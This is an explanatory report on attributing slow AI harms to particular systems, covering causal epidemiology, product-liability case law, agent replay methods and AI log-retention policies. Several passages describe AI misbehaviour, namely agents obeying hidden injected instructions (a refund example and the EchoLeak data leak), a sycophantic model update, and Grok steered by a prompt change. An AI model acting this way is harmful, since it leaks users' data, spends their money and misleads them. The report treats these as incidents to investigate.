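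Asking people how lonely they were before they first used the chatbot would reveal this error, but it would not be enough if chatbot use and loneliness each affect the other, which Li and colleagues consider possible. Suppose a woman's chatbot use in January makes her lonelier in February, and her loneliness in February makes her use it more in March. If researchers ignore her loneliness in February, they will blame her use in March for a problem that came before it, but if they adjust for that loneliness in the usual way, they will remove part of the effect of her use in January. Höfler describes methods, developed largely by the epidemiologist James Robins, that can handle this kind of feedback. These methods need repeated, dated measurements of both use and loneliness, and they still fail if something important was not measured.

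Researchers also have to decide what to compare the chatbot with. An evening with a chatbot might leave someone lonelier than an evening with a friend but less lonely than an evening alone, so two studies using different comparisons could reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

Random assignment removes most of these problems, but a trial of a harm that takes ten years to appear would require half the participants to avoid the product for that long. Few would manage to avoid a technology that their employer, bank and search engine all use. Researchers will therefore have to rely mainly on observational studies for slow harms. In those studies, a shared cause such as poor sleep can look like a small effect of the product, and the few remaining non-users may be unusual.

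### Did it cause this person's harm?

Once researchers have established a causal relative risk (RR), they can estimate how likely it is that the exposure caused one exposed person's harm. Suppose 120 people in an exposed group develop a condition, compared with 100 in an equally large unexposed group. The exposure accounts for the extra 20 cases, so the chance that it caused any one of the 120 is 20 in 120, or 17%. In general,

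probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Probability of causation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | A common harm that rises from 5% to 5.5% |
| 1.2 | 17% | The 120 cases above |
| 2 | 50% | |
| 6.8 | 85% | Lung cancer deaths in New York insulation workers, compared with the public |
| 40 | 98% | Vaginal cancer in women exposed to DES before birth |

The probability that asbestos caused a given insulation worker's death depends on the comparison group. It is 85% when comparing the workers with the public, but about 50% when comparing them with heavy smokers, because their relative risk is then only about 2. Any bias in the relative risk also distorts the probability. In the loneliness example, the formula gives a 71% probability that the chatbot caused a user's loneliness, even though the chatbot is harmless.

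Civil courts generally ask whether a cause is more likely than not. The probability of causation passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, so some courts have looked for a "doubling of risk". Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), noted that a government agency can restrict a toxic substance on a much lower probability.

An early example is *Cook v. United States* (1982), which concerned Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. According to *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, the court held that a relative risk above 2 satisfied the plaintiff's burden of proof for a case "of that latency period". The relative risk varied with the time since vaccination, so plaintiffs needed to know when they were vaccinated. A user of an AI system would likewise need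 a record of when they used it.

If courts required proof that a product had at least doubled the risk, they would reject every claim for a typical diffuse harm. With a relative risk of 1.2 and 12,000 cases among users, the product would have caused about 2,000 cases, but its maker would pay for none. With a relative risk of 3, the maker would pay for all the cases, although a third of them would have happened anyway.

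### Harms that come early

The formula can also give too low a figure. In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed that it misses people who would have fallen ill eventually but fell ill sooner because of the exposure. *Causal models in epidemiology* states that, as a result, the standard methods generally understate the share of cases that an exposure caused, by an unknown amount. This matters legally because, as Höfler notes, courts count an exposure as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner.

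Suppose researchers counted the 120 cases over ten years, and the exposure produced 20 that would never have occurred without it. Suppose it also brought the illness forward by three years in 50 of the 100 people who would have fallen ill within the ten years anyway. The final count is still 120 cases against an expected 100, so the formula still gives 17%. But the exposure contributed to 70 of the 120 cases, or 58%, which is enough to satisfy the civil standard.

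*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an extreme case with two pairs of twins. In one pair, the exposed twin dies during the study and the unexposed twin dies later, before the study ends. In the other pair, both survive. Half of each group has died by the end, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

For this reason, Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, treats the formula as a minimum. A relative risk above 2 can show that causation is more likely than not if the relative risk is itself causal and the claimant is typical of the people studied, but a lower one leaves open whether causation is more likely than not. In an earlier paper, *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, Broadbent argued that a doubling of risk would be a necessary condition only under biological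 assumptions that nobody has confirmed for any important disease.

This objection is sound but of limited use to claimants. Researchers need a model of how the disease develops to find out how many cases came early, and Höfler says such models are rarely available. Nobody has one for the loss of a professional skill. A claimant with a relative risk of 1.2 can say that the true probability may exceed 17%, but still needs other evidence that it exceeds 50%.

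### Mesothelioma and depression

A diagnosis of mesothelioma in a former insulation worker points strongly to asbestos. Depression is harder to attribute because bereavement, illness, debt and unemployment can all contribute to it, and a doctor cannot tell from the symptoms which of them did. If heavy use of an AI system raised the risk of depression by a fifth, a doctor could not tell by examining a depressed user whether that person was one of the additional cases.

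South Korea's Supreme Court turned a similar distinction into a legal rule in a case about smoking and lung cancer. It separated "specific" diseases, which have a clear cause, from "non-specific" ones, which have many, and held that a statistical link did not necessarily prove what caused an individual's non-specific disease. Broadbent replies that all diseases have many causes and that the court confused proof with certainty. If smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95%.

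Broadbent is right that the size of the relative risk matters more than the type of disease. Even mesothelioma is an imperfect marker of asbestos exposure. Klebe and colleagues cite a study of 198 patients in which little or no known asbestos exposure was the strongest predictor of an inherited mutation that raises cancer risk. But a common condition can reach a high relative risk only if the exposure harms a large share of exposed people. If 10% of people become depressed anyway, doubling the risk would mean harming another 10%. Diffuse harms, by definition, have much smaller effects than that.

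Unlike a disease, some AI harms leave the text of a conversation as a marker. If a content log shows a chatbot encouraging a user to stop taking a medicine, and the user stops the next day, the sequence is evidence about that particular person, which a relative risk cannot provide. The evidence is still incomplete, because the user might have stopped anyway.

### When nobody can name the maker

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Judith Sindell, who had a malignant bladder tumour that she blamed on DES her mother had taken before she was born. A lower court had dismissed her case against several manufacturers because she could not say which company had made the tablets. Almost all the earlier DES cases had failed for the same reason. About 200 companies made the drug, all from the same formula, and they kept no records of who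 took it. Sindell alleged that pharmacists had filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock.

Her lawyers relied on a 1948 case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which, so the court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The Supreme Court of California would not extend this rule unchanged to DES. Both hunters had been in court, but the company that made the tablets Sindell's mother took might not have been among the few that Sindell had sued.

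The court adopted a new rule by four votes to three. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company must pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the tablets her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. Sindell's lawyers said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the drug. The ruling allowed her claim to proceed without deciding whether the companies had been negligent.

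The court reasoned that selling a drug whose effects took years to appear had "played a significant role in creating the unavailability of proof", although it did not blame the companies for the missing records. That reasoning could apply to any product whose harms are delayed, including AI.

Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay for an injury it probably had nothing to do with. A company with 10% of the market has a 90% chance of not having made a particular woman's tablets. The majority answered that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused. This works over thousands of cases if every company's product is equally dangerous.

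AI systems do not meet that condition. Two chatbots might have equal numbers of users, but one might harm one user in 1,000 and the other nine in 1,000. The second would cause nine of every ten injuries, but under a market-share rule each developer would pay for five. The safer developer would pay five times as much as it should, and the other would have less reason to make its product safer. A court could weight each company's share by the risk of its system, but someone would first have to measure that risk for each version.

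Most people who use a chatbot can name the company behind it, so they do not have Sindell's problem. But if the company changes versions without announcing it, users may be unable to show that they used a harmful one. A market-share rule would not help with this, but it might suit people who never chose the system, such as a job applicant turned down by 40 employers that use screening software from several suppliers. The applicant would still have to show that the software was biased and that the bias had probably kept them from getting a job.

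Responsibility can also be divided among the company that trained a model, the company that built a product on it and the organisation that used the product. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament now want new legislation, while the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the existing AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

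### The Post Office Horizon case

In the British Post Office scandal, everyone knew which software was in use and who had supplied it, but the Post Office still held the wrong people responsible. The software, Horizon, was an ordinary accounting system, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people, many for theft or false accounting, and some went to prison.

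Sub-postmasters often could not see the records that could have cleared them. Their branch screens and printed reports showed a shortfall without explaining it. Fujitsu held a detailed audit trail of transactions and a log of known errors. The Post Office could ask for the audit data but often prosecuted without obtaining or disclosing it. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2010, employees of the two organisations discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. Their notes listed the possible effect on current court cases as one concern about telling the branches.

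English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, so sub-postmasters needed evidence that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could supply. More than 500 of them sued, and in December 2019, 20 years after the Horizon system was introduced, the High Court found that its bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. Proving what had happened in each branch would have taken many more years. In 2024 Parliament instead quashed hundreds of convictions together.

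Keeping the records longer would have done little for sub-postmasters who were not allowed to see them. A nurse or loan officer who follows an AI system's recommendation could be in the same position if their employer blames them for the result and only the supplier can inspect the system.

### Replaying what an AI agent did

AI agents carry out tasks in steps, such as searching a database, using a tool or sending a message. If a run ends badly, an investigator can restart it from a chosen step, change that step and see whether the result changes. Doctors cannot get this kind of evidence about an individual patient, because the patient cannot live the same year again without the drug.

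*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund appears to be the cause, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier. When language models were asked to read transcripts and pick the faulty step, their best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14%. Shah's software instead makes the agent redo a step many times and measures how often the run still ends badly.

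Redoing one step also gives every later step a chance to turn out differently. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using an artificial four-step run with known workings. Half of the final score came directly from a retrieval step, and half came from a later tool call that normally copied the retrieval but did the opposite one time in ten. The other two steps had no effect. The table gives the average change in the score when each step was redone in a run that originally scored 1.

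| Step | Later steps redone with new random choices | Later steps keep their original random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random choices, the first irrelevant step looks exactly as important as the retrieval, because redoing that step means redoing the retrieval too. Keeping the original random choices removes this error.

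Even so, a step can matter and still have a measured effect of zero. In the one run in ten where the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, changing the retrieval raises one half of the score and lowers the other half by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. A step that always produces the same output also has a measured effect of zero, because redoing it changes nothing.

Two reasonable methods can attribute the same outcome to different steps. Shah's rule selects the last point at which a different choice could still have changed the outcome, and on Mahale's artificial run it selected the tool call in all 60 trials. Mahale's method selects the step whose own action made the most difference, and it selected the retrieval in 52 of those trials. If one company supplied the retrieval service and another operated the tool, the choice of method could determine which one a court held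 responsible.

Mahale derives a list of the records that such an analysis needs. These are the main ones.

| Record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used | To find where to restart the run |
| Input and output of every step | To compare the new run with the original |
| Source of each random choice | To keep later steps from changing by chance |
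| Model version, software and hardware | To rule out differences caused by the computer |
| Outside data each tool read, and when | To repeat the run under the same conditions |
| Which tools have irreversible effects | To avoid, for example, sending a payment twice |

An ordinary content log covers only part of this list. Developers can record the source of each random choice with almost no overhead if they design the system to do so, but they cannot reconstruct it afterwards. If several companies run parts of the same agent, they also need a shared identifier to join their records.

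A model may give different answers to the same question even on its most predictable setting. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, because the way a server groups requests slightly alters the arithmetic. A run restarted from a saved copy can also differ from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restarted it from each. The restarted copies differed from the original run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. But the copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was accurate. The saved copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed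 all the differences.

This research is at an early stage. Mahale tested his methods only on artificial examples. He published a plan for testing them on a real decision system but could not get access to it. Shah used simulated tools, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script in place of a language model. European law does not yet require this kind of explanation. Since 2 August 2026, people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions, such as credit scoring, have been able to ask the organisation that made the decision what part the system played. As Mahale reads the law, they cannot ask how the system arrived at its output.

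Replay works well for a wrong refund or a refused loan, where one run produced one result. It is much less useful for a harm that built up over two years of conversation. An investigator could rerun a chatbot's reply from a particular evening and find that it would usually have been different. But a different reply would have changed what the user wrote the next day, and the investigator has no way to reproduce that.

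## What traces of AI behaviour exist, and how long they are kept now

A trace is any surviving record of what an AI system did or who used it. Besides content logs and exposure records, an investigator may need the model itself, its settings or its outputs. The developer may hold some of these, and the user or an employer may hold others. Each may last for a different length of time.

### What each trace can prove

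| Trace | What it can show | What it usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Content log | What the user and the system wrote, and in what order | What the user did next, or would have done anyway |
| Exposure record | Who used which system and version, when and how much | What the system told them |
| Model weights | How that version responds when someone tests it | What it told a particular person |
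| System prompt and settings | The developer's standing instructions on a given day | How much those instructions affected one reply |
| Tool record | Which files, accounts or websites an agent read or changed | Why the agent did so |
| Products such as code, images or decision letters | What the system produced | Which system produced it, or whether AI was involved at all |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its responses. An investigator needs the conversation to know what the user asked and to read the harmful reply, and needs the weights to test how often the model would have given that reply.

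Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identified ways an agent can go wrong, then the records that would reveal each one. The fault may lie in the system, for example in its training data or system prompt, or in the circumstances, such as a web page containing hidden commands. The agent may also mishandle an ordinary task. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. The company said that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users could save Grok's replies, but the replies did not contain the instruction that explained them.

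Another of their cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. The public notices describe what happened, but do not show whether the model mistook the email's commands for the user's or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working through a task). The trace might still mislead them, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

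Agents that use tools need further records. The log of an agent that operates a web browser may consist of screenshots, which will not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record error messages, how the agent gained access to each tool, and the state of the tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also want incident reports to link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident, because websites change.

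Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period, citing Anthropic's 30 days as a model, and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. The extension helps only if someone suspects the system before the initial period ends. They also suggest storing logs for longer from the outset in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. Those logs would be kept longer even if nobody had noticed a problem.

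Products can outlast all the logs. A refusal letter kept by an applicant still shows the date and the outcome after the lender has deleted the score behind it. But many products do not reveal their origin, such as AI-written code when the tool left no signature. According to the law firm VdA, a duty under European law for AI providers to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 December 2026 after a postponement. The mark must let software detect that AI produced the content, but it need not identify the model version or the person who requested the content.

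### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary ChatGPT conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it or the retention policy of an employer or school removes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. A conversation that is never deleted may still exist ten years later. Temporary chats, which do not appear in the history, last for up to 30 days.

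OpenAI's *US privacy policy* allows the company to keep data for longer if a court demands it or if the user broke the rules. The company may also keep payment records and the record of a deletion request. It collects the dates and times of access and the features each person uses. This amounts to an exposure record, but the policy sets no fixed period for keeping it.

Chats also survive deletion if OpenAI has already removed identifying details from them and separated them from the account, which it may do when a user allows training on their chats. Researchers could use such chats to study the answers ChatGPT gave in a given month, but could not match them to someone who later fell ill.

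Businesses usually use OpenAI's models through an API, which lets their own software send requests. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and some features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can have "zero data retention", under which OpenAI stores none of their prompts or replies, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse. Even then, OpenAI's billing and usage data, which contain no prompts or replies, could show that a hospital used a certain model in March 2026, but only the hospital's own records could show which patients it affected.

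A court order suspended many of these deletions in 2025 because The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI wanted conversations preserved as possible evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered consumer chats and most API traffic, including chats that users had deleted, but exempted customers with zero data retention and those on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. The duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still holds some data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team can use, to meet legal obligations. The data may include conversations with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of late April, but researchers cannot study them. Such an order cannot recover data erased before it was issued.

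Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps different parts of the same conversation for different lengths of time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company erases a consumer's chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. If the user allows training, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If an automated safety check flags the chat, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the check's score for up to seven. If a check flags a conversation in January 2027, the text may be gone by January 2029, and the only trace left until January 2034 may be the score. The score shows that software flagged a possible violation, but not whether the flag was correct.

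The five-year period is fairly new. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept or refuse training, and those who refused stayed on the earlier 30-day period. The five-year period applies only to feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and to chats that a user started or resumed after agreeing. Because feedback is included, Anthropic has a longer record of problems that users noticed than of those they missed. For businesses, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same two- and seven-year periods for flagged material, and the company deletes other API traffic within 30 days.

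Google deletes chats with Gemini after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, chats last only 72 hours if the user has turned off activity saving. Google disconnects some chats from the account and shows them to human reviewers, and it keeps these for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Until a person deletes their Google account, Google also keeps information about how often they use Gemini. Of the three companies' policies, this comes closest to a lasting record of exposure, although frequency of use alone does not show which version of the model someone used.

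### A 30-day rule for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required it to keep prompts and replies for 30 days, including when customers used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company argued that some attacks can be seen only by looking at many requests together. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work.

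Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A business will be able to keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software will check it and send any warnings to the business. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can have zero data retention again for their internal applications. Thirty days remains the default minimum in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The list grew to six models on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

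OpenAI had announced a similar system in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related requests, using data that stays on the customer's infrastructure. In another version, OpenAI stores the data but only the customer has the encryption keys.

Both companies built these systems to catch misuse in progress, not to preserve evidence of slow harm. They also give customers more control over the evidence. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so one bank may keep it longer than another. If a bank's AI system harms a borrower, the bank may hold the only full log, much as the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records that could have cleared sub-postmasters.

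### Retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives reasons including research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests. The promise would also let an investigator test an old model years later, though investigating harm is not one of the stated reasons.

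Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models running for the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to API users on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every later model.

When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* in November 2025, he knew of no other developer that had made a comparable promise. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone investigating a ChatGPT conversation could test that model, but would also need the system prompt and anything ChatGPT had stored about the user. They would need the right version too, because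 OpenAI used the name "GPT-4o" for both the sycophantic April 2025 update and the version that replaced it.

A promise that holds only while the company exists may be short-lived, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests. Openly released model weights are safer in this respect, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it after the developer closes.

### Laws on AI records

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping records of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or score borrowers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the text of the rule that providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that minimum. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for organisations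 that use the systems. Under Article 18, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. The documentation covers how the provider designed and tested the system, so it would not show what the system decided about a particular applicant.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to VdA. Most systems already on the market when their rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

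General chatbots are mostly outside the high-risk category, so the six-month minimum would not have covered the conversations of Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine. Companies that develop the underlying models can sign a voluntary European code of practice, which commits them to keep each version of their model documentation until ten years after release and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

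In the United States, the most specific rules come from the states. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, including the information entered into a hiring tool and the scores it produces. If a tool rejects an applicant in January 2028, an employer in California must keep the data until at least January 2032. A European employer could delete its log in July 2028 if six months suited the system's purpose and no other law required longer.

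California's other rules mostly concern documents about a system, not records of what it did. Its privacy regulations require businesses to keep risk assessments for five years or for as long as the data processing continues, whichever is longer. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, requires developers to keep for five years any passages they redact from their published safety documents. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would have required organisations to keep impact assessments for at least three years after they last deployed a system, but the state later postponed the law's start date.

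### Records of workers' exposure and drug reactions

Rules on hazardous work set much longer periods. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances for at least 30 years, and most medical records for the length of employment plus 30 years. Employers may discard laboratory worksheets after one year if they keep the results and a description of the method. They may also discard old safety data sheets if they keep some record of what the substance was and where and when they used it. The AI equivalent would be to keep the system's name, version and dates of use after deleting the conversations.

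European rules on asbestos and on substances that cause cancer require employers to keep lists of exposed workers for at least 40 years after exposure ends. The American rule requires 30 years, counted from when each record is made, and this difference in starting point matters more than the ten extra years. If someone worked with asbestos from 1990 to 2010, an American employer could destroy the 1990 exposure record in 2020, while a European employer would have to keep the worker's entry until 2050.

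The rules also cover firms that close. An American employer must pass the records to its successor or, if there is none, give current workers three months' notice of their right to see them. European employers must make the records available to the authorities. The AI Act requires member states to arrange for the ten-year documentation to remain available if a provider goes bankrupt, but it has no such requirement for logs.

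Drug companies must also keep safety records for a long time. In the European Union, they must keep the safety data on each product for as long as it has a licence and for at least ten years afterwards. If a drug stayed on sale for 30 years, the company would keep a report from its first year for about 40 years. In the United States, companies must keep records of adverse reactions for ten years. Clinical trial files must be kept in the European Union for at least 25 years after the trial ends. Apart from the trial files, these records do not list everyone who took the drug.

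### How long people have to claim

A complete log is of little use in court once the deadline for suing has passed. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. A lost professional skill or an unfair refusal of credit would not by itself qualify.

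An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The final deadline is ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear and the person could not sue within the first ten. For a chatbot version released in February 2027, the final deadline would be February 2037, or February 2052 for a slow-appearing injury. Someone who first learned of such an injury and its cause in March 2045 would have until March 2048.

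A substantial modification to a product restarts the final deadline for claims, and a software update can count as one. Claimants may therefore need to show which version harmed them to prove that they are in time. The 25-year period would cover a harm that took as long to appear as a typical DES cancer, but not one that took as long as a typical mesothelioma.

The directive does not tell companies how long to keep logs. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. It is unclear whether courts will apply the presumption to a company that lawfully deleted its logs years before anyone sued.

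### The periods compared

The periods below count from different events, so two records with the same stated period can disappear years apart.

| Record or claim | Period | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chats (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Deletion by the user |
| API logs (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days by default | Creation |
| Business use of the most capable Claude models (Anthropic) | At least 30 days by default | Creation |
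| Gemini chats (Google) | 18 months by default | Creation |
| Text of flagged Claude chats (Anthropic) | Up to 2 years | Not specified |
| De-identified Claude chats, if the user allows training (Anthropic) | Up to 5 years | Not specified |
| Safety scores of flagged Claude chats (Anthropic) | Up to 7 years | Not specified |
| Weights of released Claude models (Anthropic) | At least the company's lifetime | Release |
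| Logs of high-risk AI, EU (from December 2027 or August 2028) | At least 6 months | Creation |
| Technical documentation of high-risk AI, EU (same start dates) | 10 years | System's entry to the market |
| Data from automated employment decisions, California | At least 4 years | Creation or the employment decision, whichever is later |
| Workers' exposure records, US | At least 30 years | Creation |
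| Lists of workers exposed to asbestos or carcinogens, EU | At least 40 years | End of exposure |
| Records of adverse drug reactions, US | 10 years | Creation |
| Drug-safety data, EU | At least 10 years | End of the product's licence |
| Product liability claim, EU | 3 years | Knowledge of the damage, defect and company responsible |
| Final deadline for that claim | 10 years, or 25 for latent personal injury | Product's entry to the market or substantial modification |

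## Retention: the argument for keeping traces longer, premise by premise

The case for keeping AI traces longer than companies and laws now require rests on four premises:

1. Some harms from AI will have a long latency.
2. Investigators need traces to detect those harms or attribute them.
3. Nobody can rebuild a trace once it is lost.
4. Keeping traces costs less than losing them.

If all four premises are true, the retention period should cover most of the latency plus the recognition delay. But a slow harm from one type of system does not justify keeping records of every other type.

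### How much a longer period preserves

The share of cases in which a trace still exists when someone suspects the system is

share surviving = probability that (latency + recognition delay ≤ retention period)

Latency here starts at the exposure recorded in the trace. A refused loan has one date, so the calculation is simple. When someone uses a chatbot every day for years, the records of the first months disappear first, and the formula gives the chance that those earliest records still exist.

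The table applies the formula to two invented harms. The slow one is the earlier example with a mean latency of ten years, and people recognise it one year after onset. The fast one has a latency that follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 3 months (mean six months), and people recognise it three months after onset.

| Retention period | Slow harm: traces surviving | Fast harm: traces surviving |
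|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 26% |
| 1 year | 0% | 80% |
| 2 years | 2% | 99% |
| 5 years | 19% | Almost 100% |
| 10 years | 54% | Almost 100% |
| 20 years | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 30 years | 98% | Almost 100% |

Extending retention from six months to a year triples coverage of the fast harm but does not increase coverage of the slow one. Each year added between five and ten years preserves traces for another 7% of the slow cases, while each year added between 20 and 30 years preserves them for less than another 1%.

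The recognition delay can matter as much as the latency. If people took five years rather than one to recognise the slow harm, ten years' retention would preserve 26% of the traces instead of 54%. Investigators who start only after a signal emerges also need the traces to last through the signal delay.

Most of the drug studies count delay from a drug's launch, so it would be a mistake to use their figures as the recognition delay. Suppose a drug goes on sale in 2000. A patient starts taking it in 2001 and falls ill in 2003, and a doctor publishes the case in 2004. The latency is two years and the recognition delay is one, so the prescription record had to last three years. The delay from launch to report is four years. Adding that to the latency would give six, because it counts the latency twice and includes the year before the patient took the drug.

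The coverage needed depends on what the traces are for. If the slow harm affected 10,000 people, five years' retention would leave about 1,900 with a trace. That might be plenty for a study of whether the system causes the harm, although researchers could not measure any delay longer than five years. The other 8,100 would have no trace to support a claim.

### Large numbers of users and early cases

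AI products can gain users so quickly that the earliest cases of a slow harm might be enough to reveal it. Suppose 100 million people start using a chatbot on the same day, and one in 1,000 will eventually suffer the harm. Only about 0.5% of those 100,000 cases would appear within six months, but that is still some 470 people. Doctors needed only eight patients to link diethylstilbestrol to the cancer it caused. If the chatbot's harm were as distinctive as that cancer, they could identify the cause years before most of the victims fell ill.

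A diffuse harm would be harder to notice. If 5% of people develop the condition each year anyway, doctors would expect 2.5 million cases in those six months. The 470 additional cases would raise the total by 0.02%. Chance variation alone is more than three times as large, and researchers could hardly estimate the expected number to within 0.02%. A large user base gives early warning of rare and distinctive harms but helps much less with harms that are already common.

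Some AI harms can surface late even though, as sceptics can point out, nobody has identified a process that would make them take ten years to appear, the way a tumour can. A flaw in a program can go unexploited for years, and a lost skill may go unnoticed until an emergency requires it. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered the views of 23 experts on security incidents involving AI agents. They warn that the six months of logs that European law will require may expire before anyone recognises an attack built up in small steps. They note that attackers have so far preferred cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, so the warning is more a reason for caution than a record of past damage.

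The evidence for delays of months is much better than the evidence for delays of decades. Sewell Setzer died ten months after he first used Character.AI, but chatbots are too new for anyone to have measured a ten-year delay. The case for keeping records for two years is therefore stronger than the case for keeping them for twenty.

### Detecting harm without traces

People often detect a problem without a developer's logs. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. They expect that developers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms, which would leave detection to the people affected. A rise in missed growths or in depression would probably appear in clinic records before it appeared in any AI company's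 data.

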